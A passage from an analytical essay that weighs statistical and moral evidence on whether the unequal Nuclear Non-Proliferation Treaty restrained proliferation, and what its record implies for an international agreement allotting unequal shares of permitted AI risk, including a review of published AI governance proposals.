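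One study, as Bressler reports, estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for countries outside the treaty and 1.14% for members. It also found that members were significantly less likely to acquire the weapons.

If the yearly probability *p* of pursuing nuclear weapons stayed constant and each year were independent, the chance of pursuing them at some point in ten years would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, or about 50% for a non-member and 11% for a member.

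These ten-year figures are only an illustration. A country with a weapons programme this year will probably still have one next year, so the years are not independent. Its enemies and its government may also change within a decade. The 1.14% also cannot be every member's yearly chance of starting a programme, because 150 members would then start about 17 programmes a decade, and more than 50 between 1970 and 2000. Historians have found far fewer, and even at the treaty's weakest point only six members were seeking weapons.

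Matching would solve the invented example if researchers could tell which 20 countries wanted a bomb. They would compare the five that joined with the 15 that didn't, find a rate of 5% in both groups, and conclude correctly that the treaty had no effect. With real countries, they have to infer the wish for a bomb from things they can observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure is imperfect. They calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. That is reassuring, although a secret wish for a bomb might well be that strong, since it would both keep a country out of the treaty and lead it to start a programme.

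As more states joined the treaty, fewer were left outside it to compare with members. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside, and all but Cuba had nuclear weapons. Most of the useful comparisons therefore come from the 1970s and 1980s, when many more countries were still deciding whether to join.

The result is still the best statistical evidence that the NPT restrained its members. If it is even roughly right, an unequal treaty can restrain the countries to which it gives fewer rights, which matters a good deal for an AI allowance. But the result cannot show whether the inequality helped or hurt, because there has never been an equal version of the NPT for comparison. A treaty with the same rule for all members might have restrained them more, but it might also have attracted none of the five nuclear-weapon states and so restrained hardly anyone.

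### Thirteen studies and a possibly unanswerable question

Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 earlier quantitative studies of NPT membership and the spread of nuclear weapons. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

This tally is weak evidence either way. A study can fail to find an effect because there is none, or because too few countries have built weapons for the data to reveal one. The six positive studies may reflect the kind of distortion shown in the invented example. The 13 studies are also not fully independent, because researchers often reuse one another's lists of weapons programmes.

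Some methodologists would say that statistics can't establish the NPT's effect on proliferation. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call such questions "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no feasible experiment could isolate the cause. Ideally, researchers would assign NPT membership to countries at random, or rerun history without the treaty. They could instead study some accident that pushed countries into the treaty without otherwise affecting their interest in a bomb, but nobody has found a convincing one. Bressler thinks the treaty's effect may be unidentified in this sense, but still regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate as the most credible so far.

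The argument then depends on how the treaty could have restrained anyone. In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Bressler describes the pessimists' view that the treaty is "an effect of nonproliferation, not a cause of it", and has no means of enforcement. He finds this hard to reconcile with the record of inspections, which helped to reveal the North Korean and Iranian programmes and gave other governments grounds to act. Inspections may also have deterred some states from starting programmes, though such cases do not appear in the data. On balance he thinks there would probably have been more nuclear-armed states without the treaty, or at least that they would have been harder to stop. That seems right, but it is a judgement about history and mechanisms that cannot be proved from the 6.65% and 1.14% figures.

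### How a good record sustains itself

Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) examines why members keep complying when the treaty has no court and no automatic penalty for leaving. Kaplow argues that governments are unsure whether others will obey and use the treaty's track record to judge, so they become more likely to comply after years with few violations and more likely to cheat when cheating is widespread. He supports this with evidence from Japan's changing interest in nuclear weapons and statistical tests on the weapons programmes of NPT members.

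Few countries may have wanted a bomb in a quiet decade, which could partly explain both the good record and the continued compliance. But the argument still helps explain how a treaty can last for decades while its members complain about it. A government that thinks the five have broken their promises may stay in if it believes its neighbours will.

An AI allowance would start with no track record, and one might be hard to build because outsiders could rarely tell whether a country had exceeded its share. Governments might then assume that their rivals were cheating. Reliable inspections would therefore both catch cheats and give compliant members a reason to keep complying.

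### Whether promised technology spread the bomb

Several scholars have tested whether civilian technology of the kind that the NPT promised made weapons more likely.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published a set of responses in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

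In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) used a narrower definition of nuclear assistance. He counted only "sensitive" assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants that could produce such material. He excluded power reactors, research reactors and scientific exchanges. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000.

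Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how each factor multiplies a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons at a given moment if it has not yet done so. A coefficient β multiplies that risk by e<sup>β</sup>. For sensitive nuclear assistance, β was 2.093, so recipients had about 8.1 times the risk of otherwise similar countries, which Kroenig reports as an increase of 711%. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, recipients' risk was still more than four times as high. When he matched recipients with similar countries that had received no such help, the estimate rose to about 13 times.

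These multiples rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them had received sensitive assistance: China from the Soviet Union, Israel from France, and Pakistan from France and China. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three in turn. But suppliers choose whom to help, and they may have chosen countries that were already determined to build a bomb. Kroenig matched countries on wealth, rivalries, alliances and other factors, but he could not measure determination directly.

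None of the three was an NPT member when it got this help. The Soviet Union helped China a decade before the treaty existed, and Israel and Pakistan never joined. Kroenig's result is therefore evidence that sharing weapons-related technology is risky, but it is little evidence on whether the treaty's promise of civilian help backfired. Iraq, Iran and Libya received sensitive assistance as members, and none had built a bomb by 2000.

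The IAEA, which carries out the treaty's inspections, also promotes civilian nuclear energy by giving countries technical aid. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving aid related to the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) compared countries that were generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, with countries that were doing neither. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. There were so few cases that the study could have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that nuclear power stations don't contribute to proliferation.

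Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier, but thinks politics offsets this. Reactors attract attention, and regular purchases from foreign firms give intelligence agencies chances to watch or infiltrate the programme. The plants also usually come with inspections. A country that relies on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. If Miller is right, the studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because a country can sign a co-operation agreement without building a power station that depends on foreign suppliers.

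An AI agreement could use the same distinction. Suppose the United States let latecomers use a powerful model through data centres on American soil. American operators could watch for misuse and cut off access, and a country whose hospitals and factories relied on the model would hesitate to break the rules. If the United States handed over the model's parameters or taught others to train a similar one, it would give up both advantages. But latecomers would notice that the safer form of help also leaves them dependent on an incumbent.

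### The threat of sanctions

Sanctions against countries with weapons programmes, such as India and Pakistan, have a poor record. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that this record is misleading for much the same reason that simple comparisons of NPT members and non-members are. Governments consider the likely penalty before they start a programme. Those with a lot to lose never start, so they are never sanctioned. The countries that are sanctioned had already decided that they could withstand the penalty.

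Miller tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when American law began to require sanctions and the United States started to impose them regularly. After that, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection were less likely to start weapons programmes. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way. Miller also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States and gave up their programmes under American pressure.

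The effect of depending on the United States is hard to separate from the effect of American protection, and in practice Washington used protection and threats together. A country with an American defence treaty may see no need for a bomb because it is already protected. Kroenig's model gives this some support. Allies of nuclear-armed states had a lower risk of acquiring weapons, but the result was only marginally significant and did not hold among countries with active programmes.

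Some of the restraint that Fuhrmann and Lupu attribute to NPT membership may have come from American power, which matters for judging the treaty as a precedent. A latecomer that bought its advanced chips from American companies would have a strong reason to stay within a small share of permitted AI risk. That reason would weaken if it learned to make equally good chips itself, even though the agreement was just as fair as before.

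### Whether disarmament changes others' behaviour

Critics of the five nuclear-weapon states often say that the five's failure to disarm encourages other countries to build nuclear weapons, a claim scholars call the linkage argument. If it is correct, the five are undermining their own treaty, and today's AI powers would endanger an AI agreement by keeping their larger shares of permitted risk.

Jeffrey Knopf pointed out in a 2012 article that nuclear disarmament could affect proliferation in several ways. It might make a potential bomb-builder feel safer or less insulted. It might instead make countries with no interest in a bomb more willing to support inspections and sanctions against others. It could also backfire if allies that lost American nuclear protection built weapons of their own.

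Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with what other countries did. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive assistance to others, or how they voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies have a meaningful effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

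This finding is a real problem for the claim that every warhead the United States keeps makes another country more likely to want one. It also fits the case histories, in which governments mostly responded to enemies and to offers of protection or aid. But there are good reasons not to draw strong conclusions from it.

In any year, the size of the American arsenal is the same for every country in Kroenig's data, so the thousands of country-years include only 67 yearly arsenal sizes. These rose and fell along with the Cold War, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the warheads from that of everything else that changed at the same time. The study also covers only one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

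The United States never came close to giving up its privileged position. It had about 31,000 warheads at the peak in 1967 and still had about 5,000 in 2011. Either arsenal could destroy any country, so a government that resented the gap between the two classes of member had no obvious reason to stop resenting it. The data therefore provide some evidence about large cuts, but none about equality, which none of the five has tried.

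Security Council votes also don't capture everything that other countries can withhold. Only 15 states sit on the Council at a time, including the five nuclear-weapon states, which are permanent members. A country unhappy about disarmament could instead refuse stricter inspections at home or be slow to enforce export controls. Such protests would be more modest than building a bomb, and probably more common.

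The evidence suggests that moderate cuts to incumbents' shares of an AI allowance might not persuade a determined latecomer to hold back. Moving from 40% each to 35% each would be a little like reducing the American arsenal, since the hierarchy would remain. The cuts might still be worth making because they would lower the total risk.

### What surveys have measured

Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog have run survey experiments on the ban treaty. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly assigned groups different information and then ask them the same question, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the information.

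A 2020 Japanese study surveyed 1,333 people. About 75% thought Japan should join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 17.7% were opposed and 7.3% were undecided. The researchers gave some respondents arguments against joining, or told them other people were opposed. These messages reduced support, but not enough to turn the public as a whole against the treaty.

The American study, published in 2022, tested with 1,219 respondents whether the American government could turn a public that largely favoured disarmament against the ban treaty. Reading the government's criticisms of the treaty reduced support the most. Respondents' views also shifted quite a lot when they were told what people like them thought.

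Japan has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, even though three quarters of the public supported joining, because its government relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. Opinion polls may therefore be a poor guide to whether a country would accept a small share of AI risk.

The surveys are also poor evidence of resentment. Someone in Japan may support a ban because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, without caring whether the NPT treats countries equally. American respondents live in one of the five privileged states. Neither study shows how people in Egypt, Brazil or Indonesia feel about their countries' lower status, or whether that feeling would make them want to leave the treaty.

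There seems to be little direct measurement of resentment. *Durable Institution Under Fire* names fairness as one of four things the non-proliferation regime needs, along with wide membership, adaptability and enforcement, but its argument is historical. Text analysis of conference speeches shows what diplomats choose to emphasise, which is a rather indirect guide to whether they feel wronged. The studies of weapons programmes don't measure feelings.

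For AI, researchers could test more directly, before any negotiation, whether unequal shares reduce support for an agreement. They could describe one to people in several likely latecomer countries. Half would read a version with equal national shares and half a version with the 40/40/20 split, with everything else the same, including the total risk and the consequences of staying out. The difference in support would show how much people objected to the inequality itself. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about four percentage points. Officials would be better subjects than the public because they would decide whether to join or leave, but there are far fewer of them and they have more reason to hide what they think.

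## Moral arguments about unequal rights

A country can resent a fair rule or quietly put up with an unfair one, so measurements of resentment can't show whether the NPT treats its members justly. That judgment also depends on the kind of fairness in question. Fairness of outcome concerns what each state ends up with, such as security or technology. Fairness of procedure concerns who makes the rules and whether they apply to everyone alike. A third kind concerns whether states keep their promises, which they can fail to do even if the treaty's terms were good.

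The political scientist Nina Tannenwald separates outcome from procedure in much the same way in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, and spends much of her essay on the disarmament promise. Harald Müller, who directed the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, adds complaints about nuclear trade in a commentary on the Hiroshima Report (2013), which assesses how well states keep their nuclear commitments. The table sorts their main complaints and indicates whether each would recur under the invented 40/40/20 split of permitted AI risk.

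| Complaint about the NPT | Kind of fairness | Under a 40/40/20 allowance |
|---|---|---|
| The five and their allies have nuclear protection, and most other states don't | Outcome | Recurs: two countries may create four fifths of the risk |
| Inspections are compulsory only for non-nuclear-weapon states | Procedure | Disappears if inspectors check everyone |
| No institution monitors disarmament | Procedure | Disappears if inspectors can check the incumbents' totals |
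| Exporting countries set the terms of nuclear trade among themselves | Procedure | Could recur with advanced chips |
| The five have kept their weapons | Promises | Recurs only if the incumbents promise more equal shares and don't deliver |
| Exporters have narrowed the right to peaceful technology | Promises | Could recur with access to models |

### The charge of nuclear apartheid

Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, defended India's nuclear tests that year on grounds of consistency. The five nuclear-weapon states insist that nuclear weapons keep them safe, and he asked why deterrence would work in the West but not in India. He said that many countries without nuclear weapons are protected by another country's, and that only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection, though he overstated the coverage by placing all of Latin America under the American umbrella. He called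 these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and demanded either universal disarmament or equal security for all.

Singh objects to the outcome, and the five can't easily answer him by saying that they are more trustworthy. Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy under President Carter, gave a better answer in the Taipei Times (2005). He argued that an impartial person who cares about consequences could accept unequal possession, because every additional nuclear state brings more chances of an accident, a mishandled crisis or a theft by terrorists. The world may therefore be safer if India doesn't build a bomb, even if India deserves one as much as France does.

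Nye's reply is an effective argument against an Indian bomb, but it does little to justify France's. Singh's argument therefore supports disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states much better than it supports India's tests, which he was defending. A critic writing in the South Asian magazine Himal made a related objection to the tests, that India's own doctrine had long held nuclear deterrence to be "abhorrent".

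The comparison to apartheid is also overstated. Black South Africans were born under apartheid and could not opt out, whereas India refused to join the NPT and kept the option of building nuclear weapons. Yet the phrase "nuclear apartheid" was used well beyond India. Tannenwald finds it in the memoirs of Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, and in an Iranian ambassador's attack on a plan for an international bank of reactor fuel.

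Singh's objection applies fully to the 40/40/20 split, though it raises the question of whether equality should be between people or between countries. Vajpayee was counting people when he called the bomb the right of one-sixth of humankind. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and would get 40% of the permitted risk. India has about 18% and would get around 4.5% if the countries outside the top two divided their 20% by population. Per person, the American share would be nearly 40 times the Indian one. Dividing the 20% equally by country would give India even less, the same share as Tuvalu.

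### Rewarding speed

As Trivedi had foreseen, the 1967 cut-off rewarded states for building a bomb in time, regardless of how responsibly they behaved. In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, argues that this hardly matters. He notes that the Byzantines kept the recipe for Greek fire secret and that, as far as he knows, no diplomats complained that this was unfair. He considers fairness less relevant to nuclear weapons because, unlike older arms, they could destroy civilisation: "non-catastrophe entirely trumps accusations of 'unfairness.'" He also says some disarmament advocates contradict themselves when they call the weapons useless and then call it unjust that only a few states have them.

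Ford is right that an arbitrary line can be worth defending. Passengers who reached a lifeboat first did nothing to earn their seats, but they may still have to turn others away once it is full. But his argument is a reason to prevent a tenth nuclear power, not a reason for the first five to keep their weapons. He accepts that whether anyone should have them is a real moral question. He also assumes that unfairness doesn't make catastrophe more likely, an assumption Müller disputes.

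A cut-off date for AI would give the United States and China the largest shares because their developers were already creating the most risk, which is a less attractive basis than speed. Governments have often given the most pollution permits to the firms that polluted most, and they usually defend this on the practical grounds that those firms have the most to give up and won't co-operate otherwise. That may be a good reason to offer the two countries 40% each, but it doesn't show that they deserve it. A developer's safety record would be a criterion closer to merit, although the two countries' developers might do well by that standard too, because they have had the most practice.

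### Consent and the neighbours' restraint

Defenders of the treaty point out that nearly every country chose to join. Critics reply that some had little choice. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes the NPT as serving a shared American and Soviet interest in preserving their dominance. West Germany, which ratified the treaty only in 1975, depended on American troops for its defence and would have risked losing them by moving towards its own bomb.

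This complaint about procedure is sound for West Germany but weak for most of the treaty's members. Cameron quotes the security scholar Matthew Harries, who found that a decisive number of non-nuclear states wanted disarmament but thought it "not worth sacrificing the mutual security benefit" of a treaty. Malaysia is safer if Indonesia has no bomb, whatever France does with its own. The disarmament clause helped such governments describe signing to their citizens as a policy for peace rather than an acceptance of second-class status.

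A bargain can leave both sides better off and still be unfair, though, as when someone with no other offers takes a badly paid job. Consent to the treaty also carries less weight over time, because today's governments inherited their membership. Article X lets them leave, but the experience of North Korea and Iran suggests that leaving would have serious consequences.

The argument from neighbours' restraint is weaker for AI, because a latecomer's neighbours would create very little of the danger. If one of the 191 smaller parties took ten times its equal portion of the 20% of permitted risk they share, the world's risk would rise by about 1%. If the United States and China both took ten times their shares, it would rise from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 1,200, even if everyone else complied. Latecomers would be joining mainly to secure the incumbents' restraint, so the moral case for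 their consent would fail if the incumbents cheated.

### A temporary privilege

William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear politics, justifies the inequality on more demanding terms. In a 2007 article quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he describes the five states' possession of nuclear weapons as "a temporary trust", with non-proliferation as a provisional norm that disarmament would eventually replace. Tannenwald also thinks the treaty's legitimacy depends on the inequality being temporary. She writes that its end may be distant but "cannot be nonexistent". She thinks members are angry because they believed they had joined a plan to transform the world and found themselves in an arrangement for managing it as it was.

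The complaint that the five nuclear-weapon states broke their promise to disarm is the best founded, because it holds them to their own commitment and doesn't depend on a theory of equality. The five can reply that they cut their arsenals after the Cold War and that Article VI obliges them only to negotiate. But their privilege is not temporary if they plan to keep the weapons for as long as they find them useful.

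The consequences of a broken promise are less clear. Walker, in *International nuclear order*, maintains against his critics that the NPT is essentially a contract. In an ordinary contract, one side's serious breach may release the other. But Malaysia, for example, promised Indonesia as well as France that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. A French breach may entitle Malaysia to refuse new duties that France wants, but it doesn't obviously entitle Malaysia to acquire a bomb that would endanger Indonesia.

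Temporary privileges also tend to last. Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, traces how a state becomes attached to its nuclear weapons. It builds factories and bases, includes the weapons in its war plans and makes them part of its national identity, and other powers eventually accept that it has them. No fully established nuclear power has given up its weapons, though South Africa, in his view, gave up its own before reaching that stage. Leading AI developers could become embedded even faster, because hospitals, armies and pension funds would come to depend on them.

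An AI agreement that relied on the incumbents to negotiate more equal shares later would therefore probably disappoint. Negotiators could instead write the changes in from the start, so that a 40/40/20 split of permitted risk became 35/35/30 after three years and 30/30/40 after six. The incumbents could still refuse, but they would have to break a rule openly, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states have been able to keep their advantage by not reaching an agreement.

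Nye set four conditions for unequal possession of nuclear weapons. The weapons should serve only self-defence, their holders should take special care to avoid using them, the arrangement should protect the independence of all states, and arsenals should shrink as politics permits. In 2005 he thought the NPT came close to meeting them. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), a critical essay on the organisations that promote the treaty, argues, however, that such compromises seemed to lock in the five's superiority. The five can easily evade Nye's last condition because they decide for themselves when politics permits reductions. An AI allowance would also have trouble meeting the first condition, since companies build powerful models mostly for profit and scientific prestige, and only partly for defence.

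### Licensing a danger to other people

Nuclear-weapon states say they hope never to use their weapons, whereas an AI risk allowance would license work that might cause a catastrophe by accident, even if everyone followed the rules.

Like an AI experiment, possessing nuclear weapons exposes everyone to risk, because deterrence works only if there is some prospect of use. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye compares deterrence to a crystal ball that shows leaders how a war would end, but that somebody might drop. Defenders of deterrence can at least claim that the danger keeps the peace, whereas the danger from an AI experiment is a by-product that makes nobody safer.

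Under the 40/40/20 split, a country with an equal portion of the last 20% would create about 0.1% of the world's permitted risk, and the other 99.9% would come from abroad. Suppose a catastrophe would kill one person in ten and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. In Indonesia, which has about 285 million people, it would kill an average of about 2,850 people a year, and American and Chinese developers would be responsible for about 2,300 of those deaths. In nearly every year nobody would die, but a catastrophe might kill about 28 million Indonesians in a single year.

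Nye argued that North Korea and Iran did not gain a right to build bombs by accepting the risks, since "third parties are justified in rejecting the risks that would be imposed upon them." If this principle is applied impartially, Indonesia can object to risks from AI built in California and Beijing.

The incumbents could answer that an agreement would make Indonesia safer. If the danger without one is about 3 in 10,000 a year, roughly what the expert opinion cited by Jones implies, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would remove two thirds of it. That large benefit is a good reason for Indonesia to sign. But a factory owner who cuts the poison he puts into a river by two thirds does not gain a right to put in the rest, and the incumbents likewise would not gain a right to impose the remaining risk on Indonesia.

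Indonesia's signature would also be weaker evidence of consent than a signature on the NPT. A state can avoid the NPT's duties by staying out, as India did, but staying out of an AI agreement would leave Indonesia facing the same danger from American and Chinese models as before. Signing would therefore show only that Indonesia preferred some limit on that danger to none.

Requiring every country's consent would go too far, because almost any useful activity puts somebody at risk, and one government could then stop all AI development. Nye similarly thinks we owe future generations a high chance of survival but not a world without risk. It would be more reasonable to let the countries exposed to the risk help set the total permitted risk, rather than only receive a share of whatever total the incumbents choose. They would probably vote for a low total, since they would gain less from a high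 one, and the incumbents might threaten to walk out. This argument about procedure has no close parallel in the NPT, which never set a total.

Compensation would have to come in advance, because after a global catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay or collect it. At an invented price of $1 million for each expected death, the United States and China would owe Indonesia about $2.3 billion a year. They could pay partly in access to models or medical research. The charge would also reward them for reducing the risk, if anyone could measure the risk accurately enough to set the charge. Money can't make up for the end of a country, so for the worst outcomes compensation could only supplement a strict limit on risk.

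### Whether fewer developers are safer

Incumbents would surely reply that equal shares could get more people killed. Moving a share from the United States to Brazil would leave the total permitted risk unchanged, but the actual risk might rise because Brazil would need new laboratories with less experienced staff, inspectors would have more sites to watch, and thieves would have more places to steal a model from. More competition might also lead developers to rush. Nye makes this case against the spread of nuclear weapons, and much of it applies to AI.

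The best-known opposing view applies poorly to AI, even if it is right about nuclear weapons, because a rival's AI laboratory doesn't deter accidents in one's own. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could be a good thing because their destructiveness makes every government careful. Walker contrasts this with the view of other realists that deterrence restrains states only "at eternal risk to humankind and the planet".

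There is a respectable case for having few developers, but it doesn't show that their home countries should keep the profits or make the decisions. A small number of laboratories could work under the joint control of many governments, which would concentrate the dangerous work without reserving the profits and decisions for a few countries. The United States proposed something like this for nuclear technology in 1946, in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for common ownership, but it was never adopted. Incumbents who reject joint control should at least stop presenting safety as their only reason for wanting the larger share.

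### From sound complaints to action

We can use moral arguments to judge which complaints about unequal rights are fair, but not to predict what governments would do. India had good reason to object to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but that did not justify its nuclear tests. Non-nuclear-weapon states can fairly hold the five to the disarmament promise. Latecomers to an AI agreement could fairly demand a say in how much total risk is permitted and compensation for bearing it.

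Müller thinks diplomats would act on a sense of injustice because they, like other people, become angry when others deny them justice. He compares two disputes over nuclear exports and inspections. Western governments settled the one among themselves, which led to stricter inspections and export rules. The dispute between Western and non-aligned countries, where the two sides were much further apart, blocked almost every attempt to strengthen the rules. Tannenwald cites Pakistan, which held up talks on a ban on producing bomb material and blamed India's nuclear trade waiver.

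These cases are suggestive, but the states' interests and principles supported the same position. Pakistan, for example, also raised the security concern that the waiver would let India build a larger stockpile. Tannenwald acknowledges that appeals to fairness may be mere rhetoric, and that the regime had by then survived 45 years of them. Her more convincing evidence is that countries that support the treaty and don't want nuclear weapons still resist new inspections or tighter withdrawal rules, because the burden would again fall on them.

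If she and Müller are right, members who find a treaty unfair seldom leave it, but they refuse to help improve it. The NPT has lasted since 1968 without amendment. An AI agreement probably couldn't last that way, because its limits and tests would need revising every time the technology changed, and each revision would need the latecomers' help.

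## Studies that compare AI with nuclear technology

Scholars have often looked to nuclear history for guidance on AI, even though the two technologies differ in more ways than AI's rapid change. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 43 works that draw on this history.

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and works that only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

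Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry over AI, and nuclear history includes failures to avoid. Because governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, people can propose equally bold plans for AI without sounding absurd. Copying a nuclear treaty, however, requires AI to resemble uranium closely.

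Hatz's criteria for selecting the 43 works probably favour people who find the comparison promising, because someone who thinks it hopeless has little reason to work through a nuclear case in detail. Some of the works also share authors, so they are not 43 independent judgements. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for example, co-wrote at least five of the works that Hatz discusses. Even so, most of the studies that consider an AI version of the IAEA stress how poorly the model fits, and this criticism carries some weight because it comes from people who took the idea seriously.

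### The Baruch Plan and the NPT

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. An international authority would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, so for some years the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and build no bombs while the Americans stayed armed. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

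Boudreaux and colleagues, at the American research institute RAND, contrast the failure of the Baruch Plan with the NPT. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The researchers doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

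The Soviet refusal had other causes too. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study of the Baruch Plan that Hatz also reviews, mention growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy, and domestic politics. Even a fairer plan might have failed. But the contrast suggests that an unequal agreement needs to share its privileges with the leader's main rival. The hypothetical 40/40/20 split of permitted AI risk does this by giving China as much as the United States. A split that gave the United States 60% and China 20% would invite the same objection the Soviets raised, even if it better matched the two countries' capabilities.

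*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that governments' incentives when they join may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next. The leader has reason to wait if it expects to pull further ahead, and a follower that expects to catch up has reason to refuse any shares based on today's ranking.

### Who is privileged in each proposal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the safety standards of a new international AI agency. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would hold the main privilege because they control chip production. Unlike the NPT, the agreement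 has no cut-off date, so any country could qualify for chips by complying. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, though China could later earn access to chips that American export controls now deny it. He acknowledges that critics could call the agreement unfair for the same reasons as the NPT, and that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it.

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace (2024) also favours the United States and its allies. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz, members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly, and together restrict non-members' supply of essential inputs.

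The Superintelligence Strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) relies more on threats than on a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, such as by attacking its data centres, and hope that fear of sabotage will deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and making the United States more competitive. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States, China and Russia deter one another, although Russia has little chance of building such a system first. A state's standing would therefore depend on its ability to sabotage other states' data centres. Brazil or Indonesia would have no formally inferior status to object to, but would have little influence.

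Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe an arrangement they call NPT+, in which a few major powers would keep advanced AI and compete within agreed norms for using it. Other countries would go without the technology and receive some of its benefits as compensation, perhaps by using the models remotely. They admit that this could divide the world into haves and have-nots, and that such a division is probably unavoidable if only some nations hold the technology.

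The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as many, by Belfield's figures. The limit would apply to all developers, including those in the United States and China.

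MIRI's proposal would apply the same limits on AI training to all members but give them unequal power over the rules. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes an Executive Council that decides unanimously and at first consists of the United States and China. It might never have other members. France, for example, would have no vote on the limit its laboratories faced. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations in any member's territory would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A state could leave only after 12 months' notice, compared with three in the NPT, and during that time the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

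### A clear line and a separate civilian use

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that a governance structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if AI threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), think AI does not meet conditions like these. They argue that AI has far wider uses than nuclear technology, has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and gains value gradually.

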